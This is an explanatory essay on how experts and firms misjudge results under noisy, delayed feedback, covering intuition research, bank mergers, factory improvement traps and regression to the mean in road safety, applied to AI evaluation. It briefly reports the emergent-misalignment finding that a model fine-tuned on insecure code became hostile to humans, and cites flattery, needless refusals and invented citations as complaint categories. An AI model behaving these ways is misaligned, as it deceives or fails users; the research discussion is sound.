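In the 1980s, Klein and two colleagues studied firefighting commanders. The researchers expected commanders to compare two options before acting, but most thought of only one. They imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they saw a problem, and moved on to another option only if they couldn't fix the problem. Other researchers in this tradition studied nurses in intensive care units for newborns, who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain at first how they did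 it, but detailed interviews about particular cases brought out the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

In the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and after each interview he felt sure how well the candidate would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as certain about the next candidate. A 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl helped him make sense of this. Meehl had reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas were more accurate in almost every case.

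The two camps also measured expertise differently. Klein's side usually relied on the opinion of other professionals, supported by a record of success, while Kahneman's side compared experts with the best available formula. A clinician can easily outperform a beginner and still do worse than a formula. Reputation is a risky measure in a wicked environment. The typhoid physician had both the respect of his colleagues and a perfect record.

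Kahneman and Klein agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, and that it needs two conditions. First, the environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict outcomes reliably. Second, the person must have enough practice to learn those cues, with rapid, unequivocal feedback. An environment can meet the first condition and still involve luck. Poker does, because good play improves the chances of winning, even though a good player often loses a hand.

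However, the typhoid physician would meet these conditions for expertise if they were taken literally. Patients whose tongues he felt really did tend to develop typhoid, and he had many cases to learn from. Kahneman and Klein therefore treat wicked environments, where the regularities are misleading, as an exception.

Kahneman and Klein also warn against using a person's confidence to decide whether to trust their intuition. People feel sure when the information they have fits together, so they can be very confident even with little or weak evidence. Kahneman and Klein recommend instead checking the environment and the person's opportunity to learn from it.

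### Which professions pass

Kahneman and Klein draw on a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, grain inspectors, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts, among others. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly. Admissions officers and personnel selectors, like hiring managers, rarely learn what became of the people they rejected. Stockbrokers can look up the price of any share they decided against. Their difficulty is that if public information could predict a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

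In a long study of political and economic forecasting, published in 2005, Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to forecast.

But the experts' failure alone doesn't show that politics is unpredictable, because they would also have failed if it were fairly predictable but feedback came too late for anyone to learn from it. One way to separate the two explanations is to test whether a formula can succeed where experts fail. Formulas often can in clinical judgment. A 2000 review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, found that formulas were more accurate than clinicians in 63, about as accurate in 65, and less accurate in 8. Many of these tasks therefore had regularities,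 but they were weak, and the clinicians either missed them or used them inconsistently.

A 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg suggests that inconsistency makes expert judgment less accurate. He asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality tests, and built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The models used no information that the clinicians lacked, but they always gave the same diagnosis for the same test scores.

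### Jobs that mix kind and wicked tasks

Most jobs include some tasks that experts judge well and others that they judge poorly, so lists that sort whole professions into good and bad can mislead. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be very good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at detecting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm.

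This makes overconfidence harder to notice. A financial analyst who is often right about which firms will sell more products may feel equally sure about which shares are underpriced, although the second judgment requires knowing something the market has missed. Klein, by contrast, had studied engineers and weather forecasters who tended to refuse questions outside their field. He and Kahneman link this restraint to clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. People in wicked environments have less chance to learn the limits of their skill.

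The research may also exaggerate the contrast between professions. Kahneman and Klein admit that researchers in Kahneman's tradition find errors more interesting than correct performance, while those in Klein's dislike the word "bias". Each side had reasons to study the professions that suited its view, so Shanteau's lists can't be used to estimate how common real expertise is.

### The judgments AI developers make

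AI development is another mixed job. *Kind and Wicked* (Walton, 2024), a programmer's blog post, describes computer science as a kind environment because the tools that run code point out errors immediately. This is true of code that doesn't run, but code with a security hole may run perfectly for years, and the programmer gets no feedback until somebody exploits it.

The judgments needed to train a model cover an even wider range. The times below are rough.

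| Judgment | When feedback arrives | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does this code run? | Seconds | Code that runs may still be wrong |
| Will this change reduce prediction errors in training? | Hours or days | A small model may not behave like a large one |
| Will this mixture of data raise benchmark scores? | Days for a small model, months for a large one | Scores may not reflect usefulness |
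| Will this dataset change the model's character? | Often after release | Many other things changed, and nobody may have tested for it |

The first judgment meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. An engineer can make it dozens of times a day and is soon right about most common errors. The last judgment meets the second condition poorly because a developer finishes few large models and rarely gets a clear answer about any of them.

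Choosing datasets also has much in common with hiring. The team doesn't train on the datasets it rejects, so it never learns how they would have turned out. It may clean a favored dataset more carefully and give it more trial runs, which improves the result, just as mentors improved the new hires. And if the team learned its lessons on last year's smaller models, $L$ and $T$ may not match. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that a new version of GPT-4o was "off". Such a feeling deserves more trust if the company has checked earlier ones against what happened later.

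### A survey taken before the answer was known

Some direct evidence comes from a survey that researchers carried out before publishing a surprising result. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Their conference slides call this "a coincidental discovery".

Boing Boing's news post *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quotes the team's description of the survey. Other researchers read a long list of possible experimental results and judged how surprising each would be. The list mixed the real results with other plausible ones, so participants couldn't tell which had happened. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the model's mentions of Hitler and its hostility to humans. Owain Evans, a member of the team, told the careers organization 80,000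 Hours that he knew of no earlier theory or argument that had predicted the effect.

The survey avoided hindsight bias because participants answered before they knew what had happened. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, cites the answers as evidence of "an alarming gap in our understanding of model alignment".

That is a lot to conclude from what Evans himself called a "little survey". It measured surprise, and people can be surprised by a result they gave a 20 percent chance or a 1 percent chance. The team also chose to ask about a finding that had already surprised them. A researcher who correctly predicts the results of 95 training experiments out of 100 will still miss five, and those are the most likely to become famous papers. The survey shows that researchers could miss a large change in a model's character, but not how often they do.

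It is also unclear which of the two conditions was missing. If the effects of training on character follow no stable pattern, more experience won't help. But the follow-up study found the effect in several models, including GPT-4o and an openly available one, which suggests there was a pattern that nobody had yet had a chance to learn. Researchers would then be more like nurses new to the ward than like Tetlock's forecasters. The study's code, datasets and models are public, so others can now practice on this particular effect.

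A developer could find out how good its researchers are by asking them, before every training run, for the probability of each result on a fixed list. One common way to score such forecasts is

$$(p-o)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the result occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a model's character changes, a researcher who gave this a 5 percent chance scores 0.90, and one who gave it 30 percent scores 0.49. One such comparison could be luck, but an average over a hundred runs would be informative, provided it included the runs where nothing surprising happened. Only small models are cheap enough for a hundred runs, so a good score would still leave open how well the same researchers can predict a large one.

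The list also has to include the right result. Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed badly and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. This can bring out doubts that people were keeping to themselves, but it is less likely to help people anticipate an effect like emergent misalignment, which hardly anyone seems to have had in mind.

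## Field studies of firms learning from ambiguous results

Few firms write down forecasts that can be checked later, so researchers usually have to compare what managers remember with whatever results the company or the stock market has recorded. Zollo did this with bank mergers and presented the study as the first evidence of superstitious learning in real organizations.

### Bank mergers and what managers thought of them

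From the mid-1980s, regulatory changes let American banks expand across state lines, and many grew by buying other banks. Zollo interviewed 45 decision-makers at 12 active buyers and then, in 1996, surveyed the 250 largest bank holding companies. Seventy of the 250 had bought nothing since 1985, and other banks bought another 16 of them while he was recruiting. Of the remaining 164 banks, 51 replied. He dropped four incomplete replies and 18 banks with fewer than five acquisitions, which left 29 banks and 167 mergers.

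One person at each bank, usually a manager in charge of acquisitions or of integrating them, listed the bank's acquisitions and rated each from −2 ("many problems") to 2 ("great"). For every merger, Zollo calculated the share of the bank's earlier acquisitions rated 1 or 2, which averaged about half.

He measured how a merger turned out by comparing the buyer's share returns over the next 36 months with those of companies of similar size and similar market value relative to book value, then adding up the monthly differences. A bank that beat the comparison group by 1 percentage point every month would score 36. The average score was −13.

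Banks that rated their past mergers as more successful did worse in the next one. If the share of past mergers a bank rated as successes was one standard deviation higher (about 38 percentage points), its three-year return was about 21 points lower. Zollo controlled for the quality of the acquired bank, the size of both banks, whether they competed in the same area and how fully the buyer absorbed the acquired bank.

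Zollo's explanation starts from outcome ambiguity. Once two banks have merged their accounts and computer systems, the acquired bank no longer has its own profit figure. He argues that managers who can't tell whether their mergers went well judge their skill by how many they have done. Their confidence then grows faster than their understanding of what works, which he calls a confidence trap. His example is Banc One, which had converted many acquired banks to its own computer systems. It used its established routines on a Colorado bank that was already partway through a different conversion, and a long period of instability followed.

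The managers' ratings are evidence of outcome ambiguity. Their correlation with the share returns was 0.06, so they accounted for about 0.4 percent of the variation. The low correlation doesn't show which measure is closer to the truth, and managers and investors may have been judging different things. A rating of "many problems" could describe a painful computer conversion, while a bank's share price responds to its whole business. Zollo acknowledges that a small acquisition is unlikely to affect the buyer's share price much.

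### Experience, manuals and variety

Zollo also tested whether the penalty for a well-rated past depended on the bank's history. His estimates combine as follows, in percentage points of three-year return:

$$\text{effect of a better-rated past} = -14 - 18E + 19C + 14V$$

Here $E$ is the bank's number of earlier mergers, $C$ is its number of written tools for managing them, and $V$ is how varied its earlier purchases were. Each is measured in standard deviations above the average, so all three are 0 for an average bank and the effect is −14. For a bank with roughly 21 earlier mergers instead of 11, $E$ is 1 and the effect is −32. Each estimate has a standard error of 4 to 7 points, so these effects are approximate, but they are contrary to the usual expectation that practice corrects mistakes.

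The written tools included checklists for examining a target, integration manuals and models for staffing branches. An average bank had about five. For a bank with about four more and average experience, $C$ is 1 and the effect is +5, so the penalty disappears. This result holds only at average experience, although Zollo concludes more broadly that heavy investment in such tools eliminates the problem. If $E$ and $C$ are both 1, the effect is −13, about the same as for the average bank. Banks with more mergers did tend to have more tools, so for many of them the tools may only have offset the added danger from experience.

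Writing a manual could help because managers have to pool what each of them saw and explain why they think a step works. A review after each merger also makes them decide whether it succeeded. But Zollo counted the tools without assessing whether their advice was right, and a manual can spread a false lesson as efficiently as a true one. Well-run banks may also be more likely both to write manuals and to stay careful after a success, even if the manuals contribute little to that care.

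He measured variety ($V$) by how much the acquired banks had differed in profitability before the purchase. If $V$ is 1 and the other variables are average, the penalty is zero. Managers at a bank that has bought both healthy and failing banks have probably seen the same routine work in one and fail in the other, which makes it harder for them to believe that it always works.

### Other explanations for the merger results

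There is little evidence that overconfident banks chose worse targets, since the correlation between a bank's share of past successes and the quality of its next target was only 0.02. However, the same managers rated that quality, and Zollo's estimates don't include the price paid. A bank that overpaid for a good target would still be overconfident, but its mistake would be in the bidding, which a manual on integrating computer systems wouldn't correct.

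Zollo concedes that regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one, may explain part of the pattern. It may explain less than he allows, because a bank that had merely been lucky should get about an average result next, and the banks with the best-rated pasts did worse than the others. Regression could still contribute through the share price if investors had overvalued successful buyers and later corrected their valuations.

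Another explanation is that banks learned from failure. Those that were unhappy with their earlier mergers may have looked harder for what went wrong and done better next time, which would produce a negative correlation even if no bank was overconfident. Zollo cites a 2002 study by Mathew Hayward in which firms with small losses on earlier acquisitions did better on their next one than firms with gains.

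Zollo argues against regression to the mean and this kind of search by pointing to his finding that the penalty grows with experience, which neither explanation obviously predicts. The test is sensible, but a bank's count of earlier mergers also rises over time. If banks whose past mergers were rated highly did badly late in the merger boom for some other reason, that would look like an effect of experience.

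A more basic difficulty is that managers gave all their ratings in 1996, so Zollo knows what a manager thought in 1996 of a purchase made in 1987, but not what the bank believed when it bought again in 1988. A disastrous merger in 1992, for example, could have led a manager to rate the earlier ones more highly in retrospect. The 167 results also come from only 29 banks, and when a bank bought twice within three years, some of the same months of share returns counted toward both mergers.

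The published version, *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* (Zollo, 2009), reports the same pattern from a sample of US bank mergers. Research on whether banks buy again gives a more mixed picture of their managers. Kim, Finkelstein and Haleblian (2015), in *All Aspirations Are Not Created Equal*, studied American banks from 1988 to 2005. When a bank's earlier results had varied widely, good results did less to encourage another purchase and poor results did more to discourage one. The weaker response to good results suggests that managers didn't take every success as proof of skill. But if varied results make a success less informative, it is hard to see why they would make a failure more informative.

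### Why pressing workers seems to work

Factory managers can misread output even when they count it every day. In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, Repenning and Sterman (2002) studied two improvement programs at an electronic components division of an American carmaker. They conducted 64 interviews about the programs and built a model of what people described.

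An invented production line illustrates the model. The crew makes 10 parts an hour and works 40 hours a week, 4 of them on maintenance. One part in ten is defective, so the crew usually makes 324 good parts a week. The manager wants more and tells the crew to try harder. They are already busy, so they drop the maintenance. From the following week, the share of defective parts rises by 2 percentage points a week.

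| Week | Hours on production | Hours on maintenance | Defective | Good parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 36 | 4 | 10% | 324 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 10% | 360 |
| 2 | 40 | 0 | 12% | 352 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 16% | 336 |
| 6 | 40 | 0 | 20% | 320 |
| 7 | 42 | 0 | 22% | 328 |

In week 1, the manager presses the crew to work harder, and output rises by 11 percent. He can't see that they skipped maintenance, so he concludes that they had been slacking. By week 6, output is lower than when he started. He doesn't connect the drop with the pressure he applied more than a month ago, and assumes that the crew is slacking again. In week 7 he presses them once more, they work through their breaks, and output rises. Although nobody on the line has ever been lazy, he takes the two increases as clear evidence that pressure works on lazy people.

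Repenning and Sterman call this a self-confirming attribution error. They point out that managers readily blame poor output on a lack of effort, because effort comes just before output, rises and falls with it, and happens in the same place. A worn tool may do its damage much later and further down the line. Workers also mislead managers when they hide the shortcuts they take. One project manager had to phone his boss every hour with a status report until a late prototype met its specifications. The team soon solved the problem, which seemed to prove the boss right, although they had already been working around the clock and the calls took up their time.

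Strictly speaking, the manager's lesson isn't superstitious, because his pressure did raise output, but he is wrong about why it rose and about the harm involved. The mistake also makes his changes hard to reverse. If he restored the 4 hours of maintenance and the crew's breaks in week 8, output would drop at once to about 274, and he might well decide that maintenance isn't worthwhile. Repenning and Sterman call this situation the capability trap.

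Over time, a manager's belief that staff need watching can become partly true. At the carmaker, supervisors judged on daily labor productivity secretly stockpiled parts so they could keep every machine running. Engineers reported design work as finished when it wasn't, and one recalled that people called the weekly review the "liar's club". Managers who discovered such tricks had good evidence that their staff needed watching, but closer watching gave the staff more reason to hide things.

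The two programs had the same general manager but very different results. The factory program cut the average time to make a product from about 15 days to less than one between 1988 and 1995. The other program was meant to speed up product development, and it required engineers to document their designs for others to reuse. They were short of time and skipped much of this work to meet deadlines. Senior managers blamed a lack of discipline, and one thought the cause might be something about Western engineers.

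Repenning and Sterman attribute the difference mainly to delay. The factories saw results within months, while a development project took more than three years, during which the staff, the technology and the competition all changed. They predict that the trap is most likely when improvements take a long time to pay off, many other things change in the meantime, and people have no time to spare. These conditions could easily hold at a company training a large AI model. A manager who presses the team to release a model within days will get it on time, but complaints about problems the skipped evaluations would have caught may not arrive for months.

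This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it, because Repenning and Sterman developed the theory from the same two programs. The programs also differed in other ways. The first engineers to try the new development process didn't have computers powerful enough to run the design software, which could have made the program fail even if results had come quickly. It was also unclear how badly the program had failed. Hardly anyone had measured the result, yet people held firm opinions about it, as with the bank mergers. The general manager called the program a fifty-percent success, while none of the engineers interviewed thought it had made a real difference to their work.

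### Incident reports from other firms

A single firm has too few mergers and development projects to learn much from them. Serious accidents are even rarer, and according to *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, people tend to treat a rare event as a peculiar case and fall back on what they already believed. One remedy is to pool reports from many firms.

Maslach, Branzei and colleagues (2018), in *Noise as Signal in Learning from Rare Events*, studied a public collection of reports on medical devices that had failed or harmed someone. They found that firms learned from reports that would ordinarily be treated as noise, without copying a particular competitor. Staff connected individual failures and noticed possibilities they hadn't considered. For example, three hospitals might each report that a pump stopped for no apparent reason. An engineer at another company who reads all three reports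 might notice that each pump had just been given a new battery.

If three pumps that stopped all had new batteries, that may be a coincidence, and someone who reads thousands of reports will find many such coincidences. An engineer can check whether the batteries are the cause by putting new ones in twenty pumps and seeing whether they stop. It is harder to show that a firm has learned something, because a drop in its incident reports may mean that its devices are safer or that its staff are reporting less. Maslach and colleagues describe part of their work as an exploratory attempt to find out how to demonstrate such learning.

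### What field data add to the laboratory

Participants in the laboratory experiments had a few dollars at stake and usually finished within hours. The banks were spending their own money over a decade, and professional managers made the decisions, so Zollo's results make it harder to dismiss superstitious learning as a product of artificial tasks. Fieldwork can also uncover things that nobody would have thought to put in a game, such as the secret stocks of parts.

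Nobody knows what a bank would have earned without its last merger. Banks were also not randomly assigned to be confident or to write manuals. Statistical adjustments can account for measured differences between banks, such as size, but not for unrecorded ones, such as the quality of management.

Some of these questions would be easier to settle than others. A manufacturer could randomly choose which production lines keep their maintenance hours when orders are high, then compare the lines a year later. Few banks would let a researcher randomly assign their mergers, but they could avoid the problem with Zollo's ratings by recording what they think of each merger before they start on the next. An AI developer could likewise take a few minutes before each release to record what it thinks of the last one.

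## Before-and-after statistics and regression to the mean

People usually try to fix a failure when results have been unusually bad. Results will then probably improve whatever they do, and the improvement will look like their achievement. This effect, regression to the mean, can mislead almost anyone who tries to fix a failure, and it may explain part of Zollo's result.

### Tall parents and flight cadets

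The effect got its name from a study of height. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, the Victorian scientist Francis Galton compared the heights of 930 adults with those of their parents, 205 couples. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to put them on the same scale as the men's, then averaged each couple's heights. The average height in this population was 68¼ inches. By his figures, a couple 3 inches above that would have children only 2 inches above it, on average. The children of short couples were likewise about two-thirds as far below the average as their parents.

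Galton thought this happened because children inherit partly from remote ancestors, whose average height is ordinary, much as water dilutes wine. But he also read his table in the other direction. The parents of a man 3 inches above average were typically only 1 inch above it, and dilution can't explain that, since parents don't inherit from their children. His reason for the reverse pattern was that people of middling height are very numerous, so a very tall man is more often the unusual son of ordinary parents than the typical son of very tall ones. Similar reasoning works for the children of tall couples, without any appeal to ancestors. (Part of the gap between two-thirds and one-third arises because the average of two parents varies less than one person's height.)

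Daniel Kahneman encountered the same effect in the mid-1960s, after telling a group of Israeli Air Force flight instructors that praise works better than punishment. A veteran instructor objected that cadets he praised for a clean maneuver generally flew the next one worse, while those he shouted at generally did better. *Mean and Regressive* (Farrell, 2010) retells the episode from a history of finance.

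The instructor's observations were correct. A cadet who has just flown far better than usual has probably had some luck, and the next attempt will probably be worse with or without praise. Kahneman had each instructor throw a coin twice at a target behind his back. Those who did well on the first throw mostly did worse on the second, and those who did badly mostly improved, although nobody had praised or shouted at anyone. Better records wouldn't have helped the instructor, because more cases of the same kind would have strengthened his belief in shouting.

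The expected size of the effect follows from a short formula:

$$E[x_2]=\mu+r\,(x_1-\mu),\qquad r=\frac{\text{variance of true levels}}{\text{variance of true levels}+\text{variance of noise}}$$

Here $x_1$ is the first measurement, $x_2$ is the next one, and $\mu$ is the average of the whole group. The reliability, $r$, is the share of the variation in measurements that comes from lasting differences between the people or things measured. Suppose cadets average 60 points and $r$ is 0.4. A cadet who scores 85 should get about 70 next time, and one who scores 35 should get about 50. The formula assumes that nobody's true level changes between the two measurements.

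### How road engineers found the error

Highway authorities can't rebuild every junction, so they concentrate on places with many recent crashes. British guidelines for new speed cameras, for example, set a minimum of four fatal or serious accidents per kilometer in the previous three years. Some roads meet such a threshold because they are dangerous and others because they have had bad luck, which is unlikely to last. Elvik (2017) writes that researchers didn't fully understand the importance of this until about 1980, and that a substantial part of what they thought they knew by then may have come from studies that ignored it.

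The engineer Ezra Hauer did much to correct this mistake. Vogelesang (1997), in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Road Safety Research*, quotes a thought experiment by Hauer and his colleague Persaud in which a ministry hires a shaman to pray for every road section that had seven or more accidents in a year. Based on real accident counts, the prayers would have seemed to prevent about 30 percent of accidents.

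Hauer also found a way to estimate the error from the original counts alone. In one of his examples, an authority resurfaces the road sections that had 15 or more accidents in three years. The seven sections had 15, 15, 16, 18, 18, 23 and 27 accidents, a total of 132. To predict their total for the next three years without resurfacing, he added only the counts of 16 or more, which gives 102. He would therefore expect 30 fewer accidents, a drop of 23 percent, even without resurfacing.

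This looks like a trick, but it follows from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. If a section has a true average of $\lambda$ accidents per period and $P(j)$ is its chance of having exactly $j$, then

$$\lambda\,P(j)=(j+1)\,P(j+1)$$

When this is summed over every $j$ from 15 upward, the left side gives the future accidents on sections that qualify, and the right side gives the past accidents on sections with at least 16. The two totals are equal on average, but they can differ a lot when only a few sections qualify. In Hauer's example, the 90 percent range around 102 is 66 to 138. If the sections then had 110 accidents, an analyst using a simple before-and-after test would call the resurfacing a success, but one using the corrected test would not.

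His more precise method, empirical Bayes, combines a site's own record with the record of similar sites:

$$\text{expected count}=\alpha\,m+(1-\alpha)\,x,\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+v/m}$$

Here $x$ is the site's recent count, $m$ is the average for similar sites, and $v$ is the variance of those sites' true averages. The estimate stays near $m$ when the sites are much alike and $v$ is small, and it gives more weight to $x$ as $v$ grows.

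### What happened to the speed camera figures

Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004), in *Costing lives or saving lives*, applied this method to 62 fixed speed cameras on British roads with a 30 mph limit. They predicted $m$ for each site from its road type, length, traffic and number of minor junctions. Suppose $m$ is 8 injury accidents in three years for a stretch that had 16. In the paper's model for one common type of road, $\alpha$ would be 0.19, so the best estimate of the stretch's true level is about 14.5.

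A rarer kind of accident needs a much larger correction. If the prediction were 1 accident and the stretch had 3, the same formula would give an $\alpha$ of about 0.66 and an estimate of about 1.7. The count in later years would then be expected to fall more than 40 percent below the original 3, even if the camera had no effect.

Within 500 meters of the cameras, the total number of injury accidents fell by 26 percent, and Mountain and colleagues attributed almost all of that to the cameras. Fatal and serious accidents fell by 34 percent, but regression to the mean accounted for 18 of the 34 percentage points and the national downward trend for another 5. That left 11 points for the cameras, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from a 26 percent fall to a 9 percent rise. The cameras clearly slowed drivers, by 4.4 mph on average, but the data couldn't show whether they had prevented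 fatal or serious accidents.

A larger official evaluation of British cameras included a similar correction for 216 urban sites. *The effectiveness of speed cameras* (Allsop, 2010) reports the results, which appear below alongside those of Mountain and colleagues. The apparent falls at the 216 sites already allow for the national trend.

| Cameras | Accidents counted | Apparent fall | Corrected fall | Source |
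|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 fixed | All injury accidents | 26% | 25% | Mountain and colleagues |
| 62 fixed | Fatal and serious | 34% | 11% | Mountain and colleagues |
| 52 fixed, urban | Fatal and serious | 38.9% | 23.5% | Allsop |
| 164 mobile, urban | Fatal and serious | 51.6% | 17.6% | Allsop |

Allsop thinks these corrections probably go too far. Engineers and police officers chose the sites for their history of speed-related collisions as well as their high counts, so the sites may really have been more dangerous than other roads with the same traffic and junctions. If so, $m$ is too low and the method attributes too much of the fall in collisions to chance. He quotes an unnamed analyst on the difficulty of choosing the mean: "Give me an appropriate mean, and I will gladly allow for regression to it!" The 216 sites were also unrepresentative, with two-thirds of the fixed ones in a single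 county.

Allsop therefore looked at a second kind of evidence, which doesn't depend on choosing similar roads. Six areas could supply figures for the three years preceding the three-year "before" period used to judge the cameras. Their camera sites had 757 fatal or serious cases in those earlier years. If the sites had followed the national trend, they would have had about 681 in the "before" period, but they had 910. About a quarter of the 910 was therefore temporary. Allsop judged from all the evidence that fixed urban cameras cut deaths and serious injuries by 35 to 40 percent and mobile urban ones by 15 to 30 percent.

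Other studies that corrected for regression also found benefits. *Safety effects of fixed speed cameras* (2015) reports 22 percent fewer injury crashes near 223 Norwegian cameras, and Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) attributes a 36 percent reduction in casualties in North Yorkshire and York to mobile cameras. So cameras probably do work, but many of the uncorrected studies overstated the benefit.

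The evidence was less favorable for the treatment of accident blackspots in general. Elvik (1997), in *Evaluations of Road Accident Blackspot Treatment*, reviewed before-and-after studies and found that the more alternative explanations a study controlled for, the smaller the benefit it reported. *Redesigning Black Spots in Traffic*, which summarizes his review of 36 studies, reports accident reductions of 50 to 90 percent in the studies with no controls. Studies that controlled for the general trend, regression to the mean and accidents moving to nearby roads found no statistically significant reduction. Road engineers had therefore been confident for years on very poor evidence, though this doesn't prove that the treatments were useless.

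### A bad month at an AI company

An AI developer that works through its worst complaints first is choosing sites in the same way. Suppose it sorts users' reports of misbehavior into 200 categories, such as flattery, needless refusals and invented citations, which average 10 reports a month each. Their true rates differ, with a variance of 5. If reports arrive independently, the Poisson distribution applies and counting noise adds a variance equal to the average, which is 10. The reliability of one month's count is therefore

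$$r=\frac{5}{5+10}=\frac{1}{3}$$

In March, invented citations reach 22 reports. The company adds a warning to the system prompt, and the warning does nothing at all. The expected number of reports in April is

$$10+\tfrac{1}{3}\,(22-10)=14$$

This is a drop of 36 percent, and the team will probably record it as a success.

The Bayesian route gives the same answer and makes it easier to see why. Road researchers usually describe how true rates vary between sites with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its mean is $a/b$ and its variance is $a/b^2$, so a mean of 10 and a variance of 5 require $a=20$ and $b=2$. A month with 22 reports adds 22 to $a$ and 1 to $b$, and the new mean is

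$$\frac{20+22}{2+1}=14$$

Knowing about the other categories is thus worth as much as having watched this one for two earlier months and counted 20 reports, so the bad month counts as only one month out of three. Hauer's formula gives the same estimate, because $\alpha$ is two-thirds, and two-thirds of 10 plus one-third of 22 is 14.

April's count will vary around 14, but it has about a 95 percent chance of being below 22. Even a harmful change could look like a fix. If the warning made invented citations 20 percent more common, the company should still expect about 17 reports, 24 percent fewer than in March. If the warning halved the problem, reports would fall to about 7, and the team would credit it with a 68 percent reduction.

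Something may have gone wrong in March. The formula assumes that true rates are stable, and while a road usually stays the same from year to year, an AI company may have changed its model the week before. How seriously to take this possibility depends partly on the number of categories. In the example, a category has about a 0.6 percent chance of reaching 22 or more in a given month. With 200 categories, the company should expect about one to do so each month even if nothing has changed. With five categories, the chance that any of them does so is about 3 percent, so a change in the model would be a much more plausible explanation.

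These figures are invented, so they show only how large the effect could be. A company can't use the road studies to estimate the effect in its own data, because the reliability of its counts depends on how much its own categories differ from each other. It is still unclear how much of the apparent success of real fixes to AI models comes from regression to the mean.

### Test scores and the best of twenty fixes

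Companies also judge fixes by running evaluations, and test scores contain noise too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set that the developer could have asked. If a model misbehaves on a share $p$ of $n$ independent test prompts, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose the old model misbehaves on 40 of 400 prompts and the new one on 28 of another 400. The rate has fallen from 10 to 7 percent, but the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so a gap of 3 could easily be chance. Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces the standard error. If the old model alone fails on 20 prompts, the new model alone fails on 8, and both fail on another 20, it falls to about 1.3 points and the same gap becomes fairly convincing. But if the 400 prompts are 40 questions worded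 ten ways each, they may contain little more information than 40 prompts would.

Regression to the mean returns when the company builds its test from past failures. A model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Imagine 1,000 prompts, of which 100 trip the model half the time and 900 trip it 5 percent of the time. A single run produces about 95 failures. If engineers collect those 95 prompts and run the unchanged model on them again, it will fail only about 27, an apparent improvement of 71 percent. The engineers can avoid this by running the old model again alongside the new one. (Training the new model on those very prompts would also raise its score, but that is a different error.)

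A similar problem arises when a team compares many possible fixes. Suppose it tries twenty, none of which has any effect, and tests each on its own random set of 400 prompts. The true failure rate is 10 percent throughout, and each measured rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. On average, the lowest of the twenty measured rates will be about 1.9 standard errors below the true rate, so the best-scoring fix will appear to have cut failures to about 7.2 percent.

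If the fixes do differ, the winner is probably better than average, but by less than its score suggests. Suppose their true effects vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The reliability of a score is then $1/(1+2.25)$, or about 0.31. The winner would typically score 3.4 points above the average candidate but actually be about 1 point better. The team should still choose it, since no other fix has a higher expected effect, but it shouldn't promise 3.4 points. OpenAI's practice of testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them could have the same problem if the company keeps those that scored best, because the combined model would contain several adjustments with inflated scores.

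### Fewer reports of the same behavior

User reports can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with either the fix or regression. The number of reports is roughly

$$\text{reports}=\text{relevant conversations}\times\text{failure rate}\times\text{share of failures reported}$$

and a fix is supposed to change only the failure rate. If 200,000 conversations a month involve citations, 1 percent of them go wrong, and users report 1.1 percent of the failures, the company gets 22 reports. People who have been caught out may stop asking the model for citations. Others may go on asking but no longer bother to complain, especially once the newspapers have lost interest. If the share reported drops to 0.55 percent, there will be 11 reports and just as many invented citations.

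Mountain and colleagues faced a similar problem, because about 5 percentage points of the fall in accidents at speed cameras came from drivers moving to other roads, where they may still have had accidents. They could separate the effect of this move from that of slower driving only because they had measured the traffic. An AI developer can likewise count the relevant conversations and check a random sample of them instead of waiting for users to complain.

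### Making the comparison fairer

The simplest remedy is to see what happens to categories that nobody tried to fix. Vogelesang describes a version in which researchers take untreated sites, fit a straight line that predicts each site's later count from its earlier one, and apply the line to the treated sites. With the 200 categories, the line would be close to

$$\text{next month}=6.7+\tfrac{1}{3}\times\text{this month}$$

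If invented citations fell from 22 to 11, the company would compare 11 with the predicted 14 and estimate a reduction of about 21 percent instead of 50. This comparison works only if the untreated categories resemble the treated one. A company that always fixes the most alarming faults can compare them only with trivial ones, a problem much like the one Allsop complained about in road safety. Choosing at random which faults to fix first would be more reliable, although such experiments are rare in road safety. Elvik (2021), in *Why are there so few experimental road safety evaluation studies*, reports that most of these experiments found no effect, which may have discouraged researchers from running more.

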